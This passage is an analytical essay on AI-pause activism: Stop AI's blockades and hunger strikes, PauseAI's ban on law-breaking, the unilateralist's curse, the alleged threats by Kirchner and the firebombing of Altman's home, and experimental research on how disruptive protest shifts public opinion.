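People on LessWrong have argued over whether even lawful protests put a cause's reputation at risk. One member thought that passers-by instinctively connect protest with riots and vandalism, that AI companies would encourage the connection, and that placards don't show people that experts share the protesters' worry. A PauseAI organiser replied that hardly anyone outside the forum thinks this way, but when the critic asked for evidence, the organiser said there was no good dataset. Another supporter of the protests, who had handed out flyers, reported that most people already disliked AI and that a quarter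 to a half were open to the idea that it could cause extinction. These impressions from street conversations are little evidence of how people react to a blockade.

Police can clear a blockade in an afternoon, but a damaged reputation takes longer to repair, and whether the movement could recover depends partly on how much time is left. If Kaufmyn was right that humanity might have only one to three years, the movement would have little time to recover from a mistake, so her own forecast was a reason to be careful about tactics. With decades left, the movement could recover from a foolish blockade, but it would also have had less reason to hold one.

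There is some evidence against the critic's fear that blockades turn engineers against the cause. In July 2026, nearly two years after the first blockade, staff at several AI companies asked Washington to support international work on pacing AI. The blockades cannot have alienated all the staff, though some may have refused to sign because of the blockades.

Blockades, unlike hunger strikes, also take more than one person, which gives some protection against a lone misjudgment. But that protection weakens as more people are able to join, and Stop AI could draw on more than ten people to find the five who sat down in February 2025. If a hundred could join, the chance that at least five would misjudge the plan is above 99.9%, on the same assumptions that gave about 1% for a group of ten.

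### Had the activists heard the objections?

In the simplest version of the model, each person knows only their own estimate, but the activists knew much more. Stop AI's organiser debated the blockades with critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, though only after the first two, and the group carried on. Trazzi and Reichstadter had both talked to sceptics before they began to fast.

The principle of conformity, however, requires a person not only to hear objections but also to become less likely to act because others disagree, even if their arguments seem weak. Nothing Reichstadter or Trazzi has said in public suggests that the number of people who disagreed made any difference to them.

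They might answer that those people were not independent witnesses, since members of the two forums read the same writers and could easily share a prejudice. One LessWrong member who had reviewed research on large nonviolent protests put the chance that they work at about 90%. The member had seen many people claim, despite the evidence, that such protests fail or backfire, and concluded that intuitions about protest are often badly calibrated. The member was much less sure about hunger strikes. The strikers were not independent of each other either. Trazzi followed Reichstadter's example and Sheremet followed Trazzi's, so their three fasts may reflect little more than one person's judgment.

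Some of the disagreement is about duty, and the curse is less relevant there. Before her trial, Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that she was "just focused on getting the message out". Someone who believes it is wrong to stand by may protest without expecting to change anything, so it makes no sense to tell them they have overestimated the benefits. But few activists justify their protests by duty alone. Reichstadter told KTVU that the sit-in at Anthropic was "the first step in mobilizing the mass collective action" that would end AI development. Anyone making that prediction should ask why so few other people who want the same thing expect it to come true.

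### Whom to defer to

The critic on the Effective Altruism Forum seems to have had in mind the people who read such forums. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of the first people to worry about AI came from it. Holly Elmore denies that the movement has any authority over her. In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, a collection of brief forum posts, she described a critic who wanted community "mechanisms" to prevent "unilateral action" by her. The dispute was over protests that she had at first described incorrectly. She corrected the description and apologised, but said that PauseAI US was not an effective altruist organisation, was not seeking the community's approval and would not submit to such mechanisms.

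Her refusal is reasonable. Many forum members work for AI companies or have friends who do, and they may be slow to approve of protests against them. They also have no special knowledge of protest. Samin suggested a better test for the hunger strikes, which was to ask people who understand how movements achieve their goals. He was willing to bet that they would disapprove, though he hadn't asked them.

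Machine-learning experts are the right people to consult about whether AI is dangerous, but someone can be right about the danger and know nothing about how chaining a door shut affects public opinion. The public has the best claim to decide how much risk it will accept, and most Americans in the poll that Stop AI's organiser cited wanted regulators to prevent superintelligence. But people who share that goal may not approve of the activists' methods, and an activist who treats their agreement as approval is appealing to public opinion selectively.

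The most relevant judges are probably other people who want AI stopped, know something about campaigning and would suffer if the cause lost its reputation. Most of them oppose law-breaking. PauseAI forbids it, and Formosa Deportiva calls direct action a tactic that other AI campaigns have rejected. Elmore does not allow law-breaking in her own group either, even though she refuses to take orders from effective altruists. So the objection does not depend on letting a web forum veto protest tactics.

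### The companies act alone too

The activists' best reply is that the AI companies are far bigger unilateralists. Gazetteer SF reported that at the press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, David Krueger of Evitable said the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads" and expected people to lie down and take it. Reichstadter told Futurism during his hunger strike that none of them had a right to be "consciously endangering my life, my family's life, all of our lives". The Pull the Plug members who interrupted the Nvidia dinner shouted that they had not consented.

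The curse fits the companies quite well. Several of them can build more powerful AI, none needs the others' permission, each can think of itself as the good guys, and the one most confident of its own safety has the least reason to wait. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticises a respectable version of this reasoning. He was replying to the blogger Scott Alexander, who opposes the idea that worried employees should quit at once and warn the world. Alexander would rather keep open a plan in which careful companies race ahead, build dangerous AI before anyone else and use their lead to make it safe. Buterin argues that in practice this is the same as the openly nationalistic plan to win the race, since in both the "good guys" speed up to get there before the bad guys.

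The companies' case is also worse than the one in the model, which assumes a shared goal. Anthropic's shareholders gain if the company races ahead, while the risk falls on everybody. Activists who chain a door gain very little and may go to jail for it.

This supports the activists' complaint, but it doesn't show that blockades are a good response. A hostage held at gunpoint has every right to fight back, but the other hostages still have reason to care when he does it. It would also be odd for activists to condemn Amodei for trusting his own judgment on a matter that affects everyone and then rely only on their own judgment about tactics. Stop AI owes the public some caution too, though far less than the companies do, because much less is at stake in its decisions.

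Activists also reply that doing nothing imposes a risk. Katja Grace argues this in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), published nine days before the protests at Anthropic. She thinks stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding stopping too much. She expects badly designed rules mostly to slow AI by accident, which she considers a minor harm, and she doubts that a world that paused would forget to start again. She also disagrees with people who see the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god" that nobody should wake. If she is right, the forum critic worried too much about clumsy policy.

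Grace's argument is about how much to stop AI, though, and doesn't cover which tactics make a halt more likely. The model already measures an initiative's value as the difference between acting and not acting, so it includes the danger of inaction. If a blockade does not change the chance of a treaty, the size of the catastrophe adds nothing in the blockade's favour. If it makes a treaty even slightly less likely, Grace's reasoning counts heavily against the blockade.

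Another reply is that a movement that waits for agreement may never act. The picket proposal is some evidence for this. Forum members disliked the idea in 2023, but by autumn 2026 former lab employees were speaking at rallies outside Anthropic and the heads of the main companies were talking about slowing down. If everyone had deferred to the forums, PauseAI might not have held its first small protests.

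But activists can conform without waiting for unanimity, and they can do a lot through lawful protest in the meantime. The PauseAI organiser on LessWrong argued that small protests are the only way to get big ones, while admitting that attendance in San Francisco had stayed at about 25 to 40. A veteran of internet-freedom campaigns and of protests over a German railway station answered that those had been large almost from the start. Someone else suggested that both were partly right, because large protests usually follow a shocking event, but only where an organisation is ready for it. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany's established environmental movement brought out crowds, while there was almost no protest in countries without one. PauseAI, which had never used a blockade, also saw its sign-ups jump after the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation.

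### Risking one's own life

The objection looks weaker against hunger strikes, because the main harm falls on the person who chose it. During the strikes of September 2025, one LessWrong member argued that the strong moral rules against unilaterally risking other people's lives mostly don't apply to risking one's own. The member pointed out that medical ethics treats researchers who experiment on themselves as a special case. The member was willing to die to reduce the chance of human extinction by a small percentage and called the arithmetic trivial.

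Another member disagreed that the rules lapse. This member thought enough people have thrown their lives away for causes to justify a rule against doing so, however good the calculation looks. They worried that people who already want to die might use extinction as a reason instead of getting help. A commenter on *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy*, the Effective Altruism Forum's thread about Reichstadter, could not say exactly where legitimate protest ends and "delusional self-harm" begins, but felt that this strike was closer to self-harm.

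Samin took a position in between. He said that he too would die for a small reduction in the risk, and that he had once risked years in prison. But he thought that most people who believe they face such a choice are mistaken. He proposed that the community adopt a strong presumption that anyone who decides to sacrifice their life has miscalculated, "especially if a community that shares their values disagrees" about what the sacrifice would achieve. This is the principle of conformity with a higher bar, and the condition about shared values avoids deferring to people who want something else.

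The norm seems right for anyone prepared to die. A mistake would be permanent, the person making it is often frightened or exhausted, and their friends' bias towards keeping them alive is useful. The norm is less convincing against a fast of a few days, where a mistake does much less harm. One forum member thought that supporters should show solidarity with the strikers instead of criticising them. Samin answered that a community too polite to call a sacrifice pointless would see more pointless sacrifices, and that he would want people to tell him if he were doing something stupid. He was surely right, since criticism is how a group pools its judgments.

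A hunger strike can also harm people who copy it, because they may not stop in time. After almost two weeks without food, Reichstadter coached Sheremet on a video call about what to take during Sheremet's own fast, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025). Reichstadter later told Gazetteer SF that he had stopped because his "body was beginning to shut down". The forum discussed a far more extreme precedent, the Buddhist monk Thich Quang Duc, who burned himself to death in Saigon in 1963 to protest against the persecution of Buddhists. He acted after petitions and other protests had failed and with his community's blessing, so his protest passes Samin's test. But the sociologist Michael Biggs identified more than 500 such deaths in the following four decades, and many of them seem to have achieved nothing.

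### King and Rawls on when to act

Martin Luther King faced a version of the objection in April 1963, when eight white clergymen in Alabama called the demonstrations against segregation in Birmingham unwise and untimely. King answered in his *Letter from Birmingham Jail* that "wait" had almost always meant "never". Despite the urgency, he still expected protesters to prepare, and he listed four steps in a nonviolent campaign: collecting the facts to establish that there is an injustice, negotiating, what he called self-purification, and only then direct action. Self-purification meant workshops in which volunteers asked themselves whether they could take blows without hitting back and endure jail. King's campaign also negotiated with the city's merchants, who promised to take down humiliating signs but mostly didn't, and it twice postponed its protests to avoid interfering with a mayoral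 election.

Stop AI took these steps out of order, if it took them all. It blocked OpenAI's doors in 2024. A year later, on the first day of his hunger strike, Reichstadter asked for a meeting with Amodei. Stop AI could say that others had already tried asking, since the open letter of 2023 had gone unheeded. Callender came closer to King's sequence, with more than a month of ordinary demonstrations at OpenAI before he stopped eating. King had also been invited to Birmingham by a local civil rights group. The people Stop AI wants to protect include everyone alive, and nearly all of them have never heard of the group, so they could not have invited it to act for them.

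In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls set three conditions for justified civil disobedience in a nearly just society. The protest should target a clear and serious injustice, such as the denial of basic liberties. Normal political appeals should have failed, although Rawls thought people need not try them first in extreme cases. And dissenters may have to coordinate with other groups whose complaints are equally strong, because respect for the law could collapse if every such group broke it at once, and the public can consider only a limited number of protests. Ideally, Rawls thought, the aggrieved minorities would form an alliance to regulate the overall level of dissent.

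Rawls's reason for restraint differs from the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues worry about people who misjudge an action, whereas Rawls's groups could all be right and still do harm together. His condition applies directly to campaigns against AI. Stop AI wants superintelligence banned, the Sunrise Movement wants politicians to refuse the industry's money, and Pull the Plug targets Nvidia and the data company Palantir. Each might be justified in occupying a lobby, but if there were a new occupation every week, people in the city would soon stop asking what any of them was about.

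Rawls's first condition is harder for the activists to meet. He thought of civil disobedience as an appeal to principles of justice that the majority already holds, and everybody already agrees that it would be wrong to kill everyone. The dispute is about whether AI is likely to do it, which a sit-in cannot settle. Reichstadter's complaint that no company has the right to endanger his family fits Rawls's account better, because it is about imposing risk without consent, and a person can accept it while thinking the risk is fairly small. Rawls also thought that dissenters could be within their rights and still act unwisely if all they did was provoke the majority, which is close to what the forum critic feared.

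### What rules and removals can control

PauseAI's ban on law-breaking is the simplest remedy. It spares members from estimating the effect of each blockade, and it protects the group's reputation by giving Elmore a definite rule to cite. She told Goldman that PauseAI also vets volunteers and tightly controls its messaging. The vetting covers people who take on a role, but it did not cover everyone on PauseAI's public chat server, whose members included the man later accused of firebombing Altman's home.

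The ban does not bind people who leave. Elmore's expulsion of Kirchner and Reichstadter kept PauseAI US out of the blockades but didn't prevent them, and it left the two men in a new group, Stop AI, without the colleagues who had argued against law-breaking. PauseAI US says it has not worked with Stop AI since Stop AI began, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Journalists still grouped the two together after the firebombing, partly because their names are similar.

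Stop AI has tried internal democracy. Its members had recently elected Matthew Hall as leader when they fell out with Kirchner in November 2025, and by the following April five people shared the leadership. A vote can stop the group's most reckless member from speaking for everyone. It does much less about the unilateralist's curse, because the voters have already decided that blockades are a good idea. If only people who put a high value on blockades join, the average of their estimates will also be high, and they are likely to vote on where to hold a blockade rather than whether to hold one.

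Stop AI had firmer control because it could withhold money and membership. After Kirchner allegedly assaulted a colleague who refused him access to the group's funds, Stop AI kept the money from him, told the police that it feared for AI developers and expelled him, according to a statement reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. Funders could control a whole group in the same way by setting conditions. But an action that costs little needs few backers, and a hunger striker needs no funder. Pull the Plug relies on an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry, so it may have to persuade only one person that its plans are sensible.

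Reichstadter has been the hardest case for all of these remedies. Stop AI says that it removed him in 2025, while Morgan writes that he left that August after internal disputes and was acting independently. His hunger strike and his return to OpenAI in defiance of a court order both came after that. In 2026 Gazetteer SF still described him as affiliated with Stop AI. That November, police arrested him and three others at the group's sit-in outside Anthropic.

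## Threats, violence and the question of escalation

Sam Kirchner was due to meet reporters outside the San Francisco courthouse at 8 a.m. on Friday 21 November 2025, before a hearing over the chained door at OpenAI. In the press release, which Techdirt reproduces, he compared letting OpenAI build superintelligence to allowing the murder of people he loved. Just before 4 a.m. that day, he posted on X that he was no longer part of Stop AI. He did not attend the hearing, and OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place.

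OpenAI was responding to warnings from other people. Goldman reports that callers told the police Kirchner had threatened to go to several of the company's offices and "murder people". Some of the callers may have been his friends, since Omni's *Motståndet mot AI växer*, a Swedish summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes friends telling the police that OpenAI's employees were in danger. He had told one friend at their last meeting that it was too late for nonviolence. According to Stop AI, he had allegedly assaulted a colleague over the group's money earlier that week, and the colleague was afraid that he might get a weapon and use it against people working on superintelligence.

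None of these accounts includes a threat in Kirchner's own words. On the day of the lockdown, Wilkins wrote in *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat* that it was not yet clear whether Kirchner was the activist behind the threats. He may have meant to hurt people, or frightened listeners may have exaggerated something he said in anger. Kaufmyn said that he "had the weight of the world on his shoulders".

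No court has examined the alleged assault or the alleged threats, and news reports mention no charge over them. The warrant for Kirchner's arrest concerns the hearing he missed. Nobody reported an attack at OpenAI that day. Kirchner was still missing when Goldman wrote about him in mid-April 2026. Omni's summary, which also covers that month's events, gives no sign that anyone has found him.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

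Much more is on record about the attack on Altman's home because police made an arrest within hours. At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw an incendiary device at the house and set fire to an outside gate. Less than an hour later, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, allegedly threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026). Police arrested him there. Nobody was hurt at either place.

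Federal prosecutors say the Texas man charged in the firebombing of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's San Francisco home was carrying a document about "our impending extinction" that named AI executives. The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s San Francisco* quotes its writer as saying that, to advocate killing, "I must lead by example". The federal charges concern the device and the damage, and carry up to 10 and 20 years in prison. California has separately charged him with eight offences, including attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, for Altman and a security guard. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the state charges carry between 19 years and life, according to The Indian Express' *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home*.

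The two sides disagree mainly about what he intended. Attempted murder in California requires an intent to kill, and recklessness is not enough. Jenkins called the attack targeted, and an FBI official called it planned. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) reports that Diamond Ward, the public defender, called it "a property crime at best" and the attempted murder charge excessive. She told reporters in May that he had been publicly advocating peaceful measures against the dangers of AI and had acted out of a mental health crisis, with no wish to harm, according to the Associated Press (2026). The document is probably the prosecution's best evidence of intent. His mental health matters to the defence because California lets jurors consider mental illness when deciding whether a defendant actually formed an intent to kill.

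Judge Kenneth Wine kept Moreno-Gama in jail without bail. According to Courthouse News, Wine accepted that Moreno-Gama may be seriously mentally ill but said he had to protect the public from someone who would throw a firebomb at a house, "no matter how incompetently". Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty on 5 May. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were trying to identify a woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout for him, because they thought she might have been a co-conspirator. The call alone is weak evidence of a plot.

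On 8 July, the court heard that the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the OpenAI CEO's home has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which in California means treatment in place of prosecution. His lawyers were not seeking diversion at that point. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there was enough evidence for a trial, as ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026) reports. It is unclear whether that hearing took place. As of July, no court had convicted him.

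### The suspects and the groups

Kirchner helped found Stop AI and was a leading member until the week he disappeared. Moreno-Gama's connection to PauseAI was much weaker. PauseAI said that he had joined its public chat server two years before the attack and posted 34 messages, none of them an explicit call to violence. In one, dated 3 December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." That could also refer to lawful action, such as a petition. Elmore said that the server was separate from the channels PauseAI US uses for organising, and that Moreno-Gama had never gone further in its process for new volunteers.

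He also joined Stop AI's public forum, introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Someone answered with a firm yes, and he stopped posting several months before the attack. This account comes from Stop AI, and the count of 34 messages comes from PauseAI. Both groups had an obvious interest in playing down the connection, but each account includes a detail that embarrasses the group, which makes it easier to believe.

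Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Elmore told Goldman that the questions began while she was flying to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress. She said PauseAI US was "being really smeared" with a connection to the attack. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five leaders, said some members worried that people would associate them with it.

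Stop AI said it had removed both founders, Kirchner and Reichstadter, although no report accuses Reichstadter of violence. The November 2025 press release still listed Reichstadter among the "Stop AI defendants", three months after Morgan says he left, and he joined the group's sit-in a year later. Perhaps he lost his formal role in 2025 and the members went on protesting beside him. Either way, his description of himself as a co-founder would be accurate. The uncertainty matters because Stop AI's pledge of nonviolence in April covered "the current leadership", and in such a loose group it is hard to tell whom else the pledge binds.

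### Does talk of extinction lead to violence?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, blames the way activists talk. She told Goldman that when prominent people insist that extinction is imminent, nobody should be surprised if someone goes to extremes. "Young, anxious followers, looking for purpose," she said, can be radicalised even without explicit calls for violence. She cited a 2024 documentary in which Elmore urges activists to understand how little time there may be, though she did not accuse Elmore of advocating violence.

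Her argument is plausible because extinction talk provides most of the reasoning needed to justify violence. Someone who believes that everyone will die soon, that a few named people are causing it and that lawful methods are too slow could come to see an attack as self-defence. Stop AI's necessity defence used the same reasoning to justify its use of a padlock. Other activists reject violence partly on moral grounds and partly because it would not work. Research would continue without any one executive, and an attack would discredit everyone asking for a treaty, since experiments mostly find that violence reduces public support for a movement. A frightened reader might accept the warnings about extinction without hearing the case against violence.

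Some research supports part of this. *Fueling the Fire* (Nathan Kalmoe, 2014) found in experiments that political messages with mildly violent metaphors, such as a promise to "fight" for something, made people with aggressive personalities more willing to support political violence. However, the experiments measured attitudes, and few people who approve of violence commit any. A warning about extinction also differs from a fighting metaphor. A closer test would show people a forecast of extinction by AI, with and without a statement that violence would make things worse, and compare their support for violence.

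Studies of lone attackers fit her remark about vulnerable followers. *A False Dichotomy?* (2015), by Emily Corner and Paul Gill, found mental illness far more often among terrorists who acted alone than among members of terrorist groups. Extinction talk may be most dangerous to people who are already ill. But illness may also be what drives them to violence, while the talk only determines whom they attack, so without the warnings about AI they might have attacked somebody else.

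Weiss-Blatt also asked how long "the people fueling AI panic" expect to avoid responsibility. That group extends beyond PauseAI and Stop AI, since Altman and Anthropic have both warned publicly that AI could end humanity. Coxon's resignation warning had over 100 million views on X in a day, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*. If talk of extinction is dangerous, company executives share responsibility for it.

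Some of the most violent talk may not have come from activists. Obsolete describes an investigation by the journalist Taylor Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an industry watchdog. They linked an X account called "John Doomer" to Build American AI, an advocacy group whose sister organisation is a super PAC (a political spending group) backed by the AI industry. Two weeks before the attack on Altman's home, the account replied to a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle. Nobody has shown that Moreno-Gama saw it. A researcher who measured activists' rhetoric by collecting posts like these would include some that the activists' opponents may have paid for.

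Whether activists should stop warning people depends largely on whether the warnings are true. If the danger is real, silence could lead to far more deaths than one disturbed reader could cause. Weiss-Blatt thinks the warnings are panic, so in her view little would be lost if they stopped. Activists could reduce the risk of violence without giving up their message by avoiding deadlines that nobody can justify, like Kaufmyn's one to three years, and by explaining alongside their warnings why violence would fail.

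### Can protest take the place of violence?

Sizemore draws the opposite lesson from the firebombing. She told Goldman that it made nonviolent organising more important, "to give people something other than violence to do". Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who studies anti-technology extremism, agrees with her in part. He said it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of protest groups, and he thinks ignoring people's concerns about AI feeds resentment and, at the margins, violence. His advice is to listen to protesters, while Sizemore claims that protesting helps even if nobody listens.

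Lubrano's example is the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines from 1811 after nobody heeded their complaints. The historian E. P. Thompson described how machine-breaking in Nottinghamshire stopped early in 1812 and a campaign to petition Parliament suddenly took its place. He suspected that some of the same men were behind both, which would mean they moved from violence to lawful protest. But employers had also raised wages, thousands of troops had arrived, and Parliament was about to make machine-breaking punishable by death.

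Comparisons between countries give Lubrano some support. Quan Li, in *Does Democracy Promote or Reduce Transnational Terrorist Incidents?* (2005), found fewer international terrorist attacks in countries where more people took part in elections, but more attacks where governments faced more legal limits. Jacob Aasland Ravndal, in *Explaining Right-Wing Terrorism and Violence in Western Europe* (2018), found that one combination of conditions was associated with more right-wing violence. It consisted of high immigration, few votes for radical-right parties, and strong public repression of radical-right opinions. More angry people seem to have turned violent where they had neither a party nor a respectable way to speak. Both studies concern elections and parties, which give people more influence than a sit-in does.

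In *Unwanted Children* (1986), Donatella della Porta and Sidney Tarrow studied a movement much closer to street protest, in Italy between 1966 and 1973. Small-scale violence was there from the start, but the worst violence came after the mass protests had peaked, as small organisations competed for the remaining activists. The violent groups grew out of the protest movement, as Weiss-Blatt would predict, and became most dangerous when ordinary protest was shrinking, as Sizemore would predict.

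Kirchner's story resembles the Italian pattern on a smaller scale. Elmore expelled him for pushing for illegal protest, and he later fell out with Stop AI over leadership, money and, reportedly, nonviolence. Each split left him among fewer people who disagreed with him. But the movement as a whole was growing at the time, so a shortage of protests to join cannot explain what happened.

The American campaign against abortion may be the closest comparison, because many of its members believe they are witnessing mass killing. The National Abortion Federation, which represents clinics, counted more than 20,000 arrests at clinic blockades in 1988 and 1989. Arrests fell to about 200 in 1994 as penalties rose. The first murder of an abortion doctor was in 1993, and four more killings followed in 1994. The blockades may have given activists an outlet for anger that they then lost, or they may have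 trained and hardened a few people who continued after the others stopped. The dates fit both explanations. The movement had millions of supporters, and anti-abortion attackers had killed 11 people by the end of 2015.

Nonviolent groups can also prevent violence by noticing when someone may be about to commit it. *Bombing Alone* (2014), by Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert, examined 119 terrorists who acted alone or in pairs and found that in nearly two thirds of cases the attacker had told family or friends what he meant to do. Stop AI's members knew Kirchner well enough to be alarmed, and they went to the police. If he had never joined a group, there might have been nobody to warn OpenAI.

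The forum's rule against talk of violence protected Stop AI, and any group would want such a rule, but it worked less well as a warning system. It ended the group's contact with a man who had just asked about violence, and nothing in Stop AI's account suggests that anyone talked to him privately or told anyone else. A single question is a weak reason to call the police, but it might have been reason enough to talk to him.

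### What two cases can show

Kirchner's alleged conduct suggests that not everyone who passes through a group keeps its commitment to nonviolence. The chance to protest peacefully does not satisfy everyone either. If the charges are true, Moreno-Gama attacked Altman's home three weeks after a lawful march to OpenAI's offices in the same city. Neither case shows how often talk of extinction makes people violent or how often protest calms them down.

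The number of cases also depends on what counts. Kirchner is not known to have attacked anyone outside his group. Two days after the firebombing, someone fired a shot from a car outside Altman's home, but police arrested two people on suspicion of negligent discharge of a firearm, which does not suggest a political attack. In Indianapolis that month, an unknown attacker fired 13 shots at a politician's house and left a note that read "no data centers", according to Omni. That looks like violence over AI, but people can oppose data centres for reasons other than fear of extinction.

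Weiss-Blatt's claim is about rates, so testing it requires two numbers that nobody has. These are the number of people who have taken the talk of extinction to heart and the base rate at which similar people who have never heard it commit political violence. The table gives the chance of seeing exactly one attack in a year if the talk has no effect and if it triples the risk, assuming that attacks are independent and the base rate is one attack a year per million people.

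| People who take the talk to heart | Talk has no effect | Talk triples the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9% | 22% |
| 1,000,000 | 37% | 15% |

A single attack is some evidence for Weiss-Blatt if the audience is 100,000, but evidence against her if it is a million, because about three attacks would then be expected if she were right. These figures are illustrative, but the size of the real audience is at least that uncertain. PauseAI's best week brought 681 volunteers, while Coxon's post had more than 100 million views, most of them probably from people who soon forgot it.

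Sizemore's claim is harder to test, because when protest does calm someone down, nothing happens for the news to report. A researcher would have to follow people who were equally frightened of AI for years, some with a group nearby and some without. Moderators at PauseAI and Stop AI could supply a small part of the answer now, since they presumably know how many other people have asked about violence on their forums and how many of those stayed and joined a march.

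## How disruptive protest changes opinion: evidence from other movements

Critics of the blockades at OpenAI expected them to turn the public against the cause, while Stop AI expected them to wake the public up. Researchers have tested both predictions on other movements, mostly climate, animal rights and civil rights campaigns. Their results look contradictory, partly because a protest can change four different things:

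- salience, or how much people notice and think about the issue;
- agreement with the cause;
- liking for the protesters;
- support for moderate groups that want much the same thing.

Attention and public support can move in opposite directions, as they did with Just Stop Oil, a British group that blocked roads and interrupted sports events between 2022 and 2025 to press the government to stop licensing new oil and gas projects. In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) compared three years of the group's press coverage with opinion polls. The number of articles that mentioned oil or gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 that August, following a surge in coverage of the group. In a survey of 250 people in July 2023, 83% had heard of it. But only 16% of the public viewed it favourably, and concern about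 climate change hardly moved.

Support for a ban on new licences fell during the summer of 2023, then recovered by February 2025. Berglund and colleagues blame the Conservative government's arguments about energy security, since most of those who changed their minds were Conservative voters. They add that only 17 of the 250 could say what Just Stop Oil was asking for. The group may still have contributed to the fall, because ministers used its name to attack the ban, and the energy secretary called the Labour Party "the political wing of Just Stop Oil". Voters can turn against a policy because they associate it with people they dislike, even if they don't know exactly what those people want.

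Attention also shifted from Just Stop Oil's demand to the protesters. In April 2022, 19 of the 27 *Guardian* articles that mentioned the group stated its demand clearly, but in June 2023 only 2 of 34 did. Dislike of the group affected how people thought its members should be punished. In a 2023 survey, only 29% of people supported prison for nonviolent, disruptive protest such as blocking a road, yet in a 2024 poll a majority approved of the long sentences that Just Stop Oil activists had received.

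### What people think after reading about a blockade

Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff's *The activist's dilemma* (2020) provides the best-known evidence of a backlash. It reports six experiments with 3,399 participants in total, according to the psychology site Psyciencia. Participants learned about a protest by a movement such as animal rights, anti-Trump or anti-abortion campaigners, and the experimenters varied how extreme the protest was. They defined a protest as extreme if observers see it as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both, so blocking a highway and vandalising property both count.

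In six experiments, participants supported a movement less when it used extreme tactics. They tended to judge the tactics immoral, which weakened their emotional connection to the movement and made them less likely to identify with it. In five of the experiments, negative reactions to the tactics also reduced support for the cause itself, largely regardless of people's earlier views. Earlier research had found that extreme protest can raise awareness and put pressure on institutions. The activist's dilemma is that the same tactics also tend to reduce a movement's popular support.

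Activists may not foresee the dilemma. *Extreme protest tactics reduce popular support for social movements*, an earlier version of the research, reports that self-described activists were willing to use extreme tactics because they believed these would win people over. Stop AI's organiser similarly predicted that sit-ins would show sympathetic Americans that they could act too. But Feinberg and colleagues acknowledged that some people protest to express themselves, without calculating the effects, according to PsyPost's *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support* (2020).

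Later experiments mostly agree that people dislike disruptive protesters, but they disagree on whether that dislike spreads to the cause. In *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, Fuller and colleagues (2025) tested reactions to climate protests that included blocking public transport and damaging infrastructure. Compared with a control condition, these protests lowered support for the group, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax. More extreme protests caused larger drops.

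Two other experiments from 2025 found no harm to the cause. Nylund and colleagues gave 178 Australian psychology students and 511 British adults descriptions of climate protests, ranging from a peaceful rally to a blockade with spray paint. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), the harsher protests made people view the activists less favorably, but the researchers found no evidence of lower support for the wider movement or for climate action. *Out of the labs and into the streets* reports the same pattern in a large American sample. People liked activists less after reading about civil disobedience than after reading about a legal march, but were just as willing to support an end to new drilling. Donations to a climate charity differed only slightly.

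Severity alone does not seem to explain the difference. Damaging infrastructure is worse than most civil disobedience, but the protesters in Nylund's study also defaced property, and support for the cause did not fall. For now, the evidence that disruption makes people dislike the protesters is much stronger than the evidence that it makes them reject the cause.

*Out of the labs and into the streets* also tested whether scientists' support makes a protest more persuasive. Some participants read that scientists had endorsed the protest or joined it. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, which reviews the experiment, reports no sign that joining hurt scientists' credibility more than endorsing did, and little evidence that either raised support for the policy. It also cites a survey taken around the 2017 March for Science in the United States, which found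 that liberals thought better of scientists after the march and conservatives thought worse of them. These results are discouraging for rallies where former AI researchers speak. However, most people already know that scientists worry about the climate, so they learn little from seeing a scientist at a climate march. They may be more surprised to learn that people who built AI systems are afraid of those systems.

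### When radicals make moderates look reasonable

A group that loses popularity might still help its more moderate allies. The sociologist Herbert Haines called this the radical flank effect. He studied donations to seven major civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970 and found that moderate organisations received more money as the movement's radical wing became more prominent (Waging Nonviolence, 2022). The effect can also be negative if the public blames moderates for what radicals do.

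Donation records cannot easily show whether radical tactics increase support for moderates, because radical groups sometimes turn to harsher tactics when moderates are already winning the public's attention. To get around this problem, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg ran two experiments with 2,772 participants, reported in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). Everyone read about two groups in the same movement. The description of the moderate group never changed, while the other group was described as either marching peacefully or using radical tactics.

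In the animal rights experiment, the radical tactics included blocking traffic, keeping people out of meat producers' offices, dousing delivery trucks in blood and sometimes advocating violence. In the climate experiment, activists damaged fossil-fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The animal rights scores below appear to be on a seven-point scale and the climate scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

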